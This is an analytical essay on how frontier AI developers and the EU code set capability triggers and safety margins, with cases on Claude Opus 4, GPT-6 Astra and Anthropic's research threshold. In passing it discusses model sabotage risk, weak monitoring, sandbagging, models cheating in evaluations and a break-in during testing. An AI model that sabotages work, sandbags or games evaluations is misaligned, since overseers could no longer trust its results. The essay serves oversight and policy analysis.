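A strict trigger also gives developers a reason to run weak tests, which is a harder problem. A developer that expects an alarm to be expensive can use fewer tokens, a poorer scaffold or fewer trials, and every failure will look like evidence of safety. Small choices in test design matter most when scores are close to the trigger. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's biology trials measured an uplift of 1.82 times for one model and 1.97 times for a later one, just below a trigger of 2. They note that the samples were small and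 reported without confidence intervals, so chance alone might have determined whether a model scored above or below the trigger.

Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts a weaker trigger, its competitors will find it harder to keep a strict one. They propose common minimum triggers, with a fixed test procedure that outsiders can audit, which would make it harder for a company to weaken a test unnoticed. They acknowledge that no existing body could enforce such a minimum. A fixed token budget would also need regular increases, because newer models gain more from large budgets.

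Tuning a trigger to avoid false alarms can also make it miss a real onset. Howe compared several ways of predicting when small image-recognition models would suddenly begin to generalise from their training examples. The predictor that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps under normal conditions. When Howe changed the training method, it gave no warning, because the extra signals it used to suppress false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A simpler predictor, more prone to false alarms, still gave thousands of steps of warning. Frontier developers often change their training methods, so a trigger tuned not to fire on past harmless models may also fail to fire on the next dangerous one.

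## How do the safety policies in force set their triggers?

Developers' published safety policies contain few of the numbers needed for these calculations. Most describe in words an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Senior staff then decide which test results show that ability, how wide a margin to keep and what to do when the results are unclear.

### Where the thresholds lie

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds, and a model crosses one of them if it can:

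- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- stand in for the few experts whom a team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind
- plausibly carry out sabotage, in places where people rely on it heavily, that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including research on AI

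None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so a model could take over every network AISI has built without crossing any of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the omission odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

Only the research threshold is defined with numbers. A model crosses it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together bring a ninefold increase in a normal year, and would bring an 81-fold increase in a year at double the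 rate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened".

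Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company's early-warning tests also have an alert threshold, which a model should cross if it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in 2025, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

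The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets the developers that sign it set their own thresholds. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They must define measurable tiers of risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, on which the code is based, is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

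| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Before each frontier release | Regularly, with no fixed interval | At points the developer chooses, with reports on its most capable models updated at least every 6 months |
| Safety margin | No number | No number | Alert threshold, with no general figure for the distance | "Appropriate", with no number |
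| Elicitation | No method or budget | Approximate what the expected attacker could extract, with refusals removed | Add the scaffolding that real systems are likely to have | Match what likely misusers could do, and guard against sandbagging |
| Unclear results | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | An alert leads to a response plan | The margin must allow for weak elicitation |

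None of these rules sets a number of trials, a token budget or a confidence level, though the EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, one copy of Zero Energy could run about 43 trials in those four weeks. Even if all 43 failed, the result would still be consistent with a success rate of 6.7%.

Anthropic's reporting schedule can also leave long gaps. Each risk report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that arrives just after that date might not appear in a report for seven months. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 3.4-fold in that time. Anthropic shortens the gap by publishing extra analysis of models it judges significantly more capable or more dangerous than those already analysed. For an internal model, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

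### Why the numbers disappeared

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was far more specific. It set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety margin, and at least every three months as developers improved a finished model. A model just below the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still have a 1.5-fold margin. If training compute doubles every nine months, that margin lasts about five months, or less if training methods improve too.

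In October 2024, after a year under these rules, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed them. Its policy page still lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin because Anthropic had no technique that could predict it with confidence, so its staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

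Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. These predictions matter most, and are hardest to make, when ability jumps, as it did on Zero Energy.

The second version of the policy, published that month, replaced most of the numbers. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit to six months, because the shorter limit had pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. Elicitation now had to match the effort expected of attackers. Staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

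OpenAI and Google DeepMind also later dropped the numerical compute triggers in their first frameworks. OpenAI's, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. The first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

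Anthropic's current policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead and cannot make a strong case for safety, or if every relevant competitor can make such a case and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Otherwise, it may pause but does not have to.

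### Claude Opus 4 and the precaution of May 2025

The rule that staff must make an affirmative case for safety had its most important effect on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger security and filters meant to block help with weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model needed these safeguards. It had ruled out that every earlier model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could not do so for Opus 4.

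This decision rested partly on a trial in which people without specialist training wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day with Anthropic's ordinary safeguards, raised scores 1.7-fold. The trial was small and Anthropic also weighed other tests, so these figures do not establish a precise trigger.

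The alarm was probably early, since models from mid-2025 made no significant difference in the laboratory trial that CSIS describes. But the participants were not trying to make a weapon, and no ethical experiment could show what a determined group would have achieved using Opus 4 without safeguards.

An early alarm did little harm here because the safeguards were ready on the day of release and the filters targeted a narrow range of requests. However, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had made an exception only for those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from many people getting around the filters, and much less from an employee stealing the model. That may well be correct, but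 the standard is a weak constraint if Anthropic can change it a week before it first applies.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. No earlier model had been rated above High, the level OpenAI assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol.

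OpenAI attributed the decision to significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity and to the views of experts. It published no scores for Astra or earlier models, so outsiders can't tell which result led to the decision. In Irregular's tests, Astra completed multistage attacks about twice as often as Sol, but this gives only a rough idea of the gap. Astra failed Irregular's hardest challenges but took over Zero Energy, so whether it meets OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on which of those targets counts as hardened.

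OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the company still had much work to do when the alarm came. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the doubts about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Every use of Astra with tools now required monitoring, and staff had to stop any activity they could not clear within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. On 18 August, eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for environments secure enough to run them.

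The alarm was timely for the public, since it came before release and OpenAI later limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. But it came too late for OpenAI to prepare its own development work in an orderly way, because the framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level and some of Astra's work was already under way without them. Without the scores, it is impossible to judge whether Astra had crossed the threshold by then.

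*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had anticipated part of this problem. It noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, raised concerns about the cyber threshold, and pointed out that the framework contained almost nothing about the tests themselves.

The Hugging Face incident also raises doubt about the threshold below Critical. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, so none of the models behind the break-in had a Critical rating. Either they lacked the abilities that define Critical, which means a High model can already do serious damage during testing, or an earlier alarm should have fired. In both cases, waiting for Critical before strengthening internal security was too late. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at Sol's level or above,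 and it plans to revise the framework.

### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's research threshold is a useful test of how well a numerical trigger can work, because it contains the only figure in the policy that outsiders can check against data.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. After examining the private version of the report and other internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Most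 of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold.

In Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold increase, an acceleration of 1.97 means a 76-fold increase and an acceleration of 2 means an 81-fold increase. Estimates of how much training methods have improved are far too rough to distinguish the two. Anthropic also clarified the definition of the threshold in April and revised it again on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covered. Under the July revision, AI can make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been without crossing the threshold, if other factors keep the overall pace constant or slowing. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

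According to Zinner, the first version of Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in October, warned that the company might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, Anthropic added that this had happened before. On 9 November, it published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

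A trigger based on expectation can fire before the onset, which helps when measurements lag months behind the research. If Anthropic's expectation is right, the November alarm may have been early or timely. But outsiders can't judge that expectation, because Anthropic has not published which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also had METR withhold forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment.

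### Low risk because of limited ability

The same August report covers the risk that Anthropic's models might themselves carry out sabotage. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public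 version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more data for its November review of the research threshold.

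An argument from limited ability is strong while it lasts. Suppose that a model attempts sabotage in 10% of the situations that would allow it, that safeguards miss half of all attempts, and that the model has the skill to succeed in only 0.1% of those they miss. The risk per situation is then:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000

Even if the model always attempted sabotage and the safeguards never worked, the risk could not exceed one in 1,000, so misjudging the model's intentions or the quality of monitoring matters little.

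If the next model succeeds in half of the attempts that safeguards miss, the risk rises 500-fold, to one in 40. If the model attempts sabotage as often as before, safeguards would have to miss only one attempt in 1,000 to bring the risk back down. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 2,995 independent test attempts with no misses. The argument for safety would then depend on safeguards and the model's intentions, the parts that Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing.

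Anthropic anticipates this shift in its policy. A case against sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", and should later draw on restricted access, monitoring and evidence about how models behave. But a developer needs that later evidence before ability jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale, and that models could have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

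The argument that a model has not crossed a threshold tends to become more subjective before it fails. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the case in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

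METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating research in a key field in the months since its release. It would probably have rejected that conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Some of the best evidence for the conclusion did not exist when Anthropic had to decide.

### Judgement against fixed numbers

The companies have a reasonable case for relying on judgement. A fixed test goes out of date as models and elicitation improve, and a single score can't combine trials with novices, expert opinion and reports of misuse. A company can also write down a number without knowing how to measure it, as Anthropic did with its sixfold margin. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership, so the company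 can act on warning signs that nobody thought to list.

Judgement has sometimes led developers to be more cautious than their written rules required. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had proof that they were needed. Eadicicco (30 November 2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

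Critics reply that this kind of caution lasts only as long as the leadership wants it to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the third version of the policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic concedes a related weakness in the policy: developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. The company suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must provide such assessments and whether the assessments are adequate.

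Fixed numbers are most useful when outsiders can check them. The threshold of 2 did not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed it, but it let METR compare its own estimate with the company's and disagree in public. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't allow a similar check, because reviewers could have all of Astra's scores and still not know how many systems count as "many".

The reasons for dropping the old numbers apply to some kinds of number more than others. Nobody yet knows how much compute separates a model from a dangerous ability, so a fixed margin in effective compute may give false confidence. But a developer can publish the number of trials, the smallest token budget, the confidence level and the rule for runs in which the model cheats before the first trial, because these are choices about the test and require no forecast. Anterola and colleagues propose this for The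 Last Ones. A company could still act earlier on other evidence, but would have to explain publicly why if it wanted to act later.
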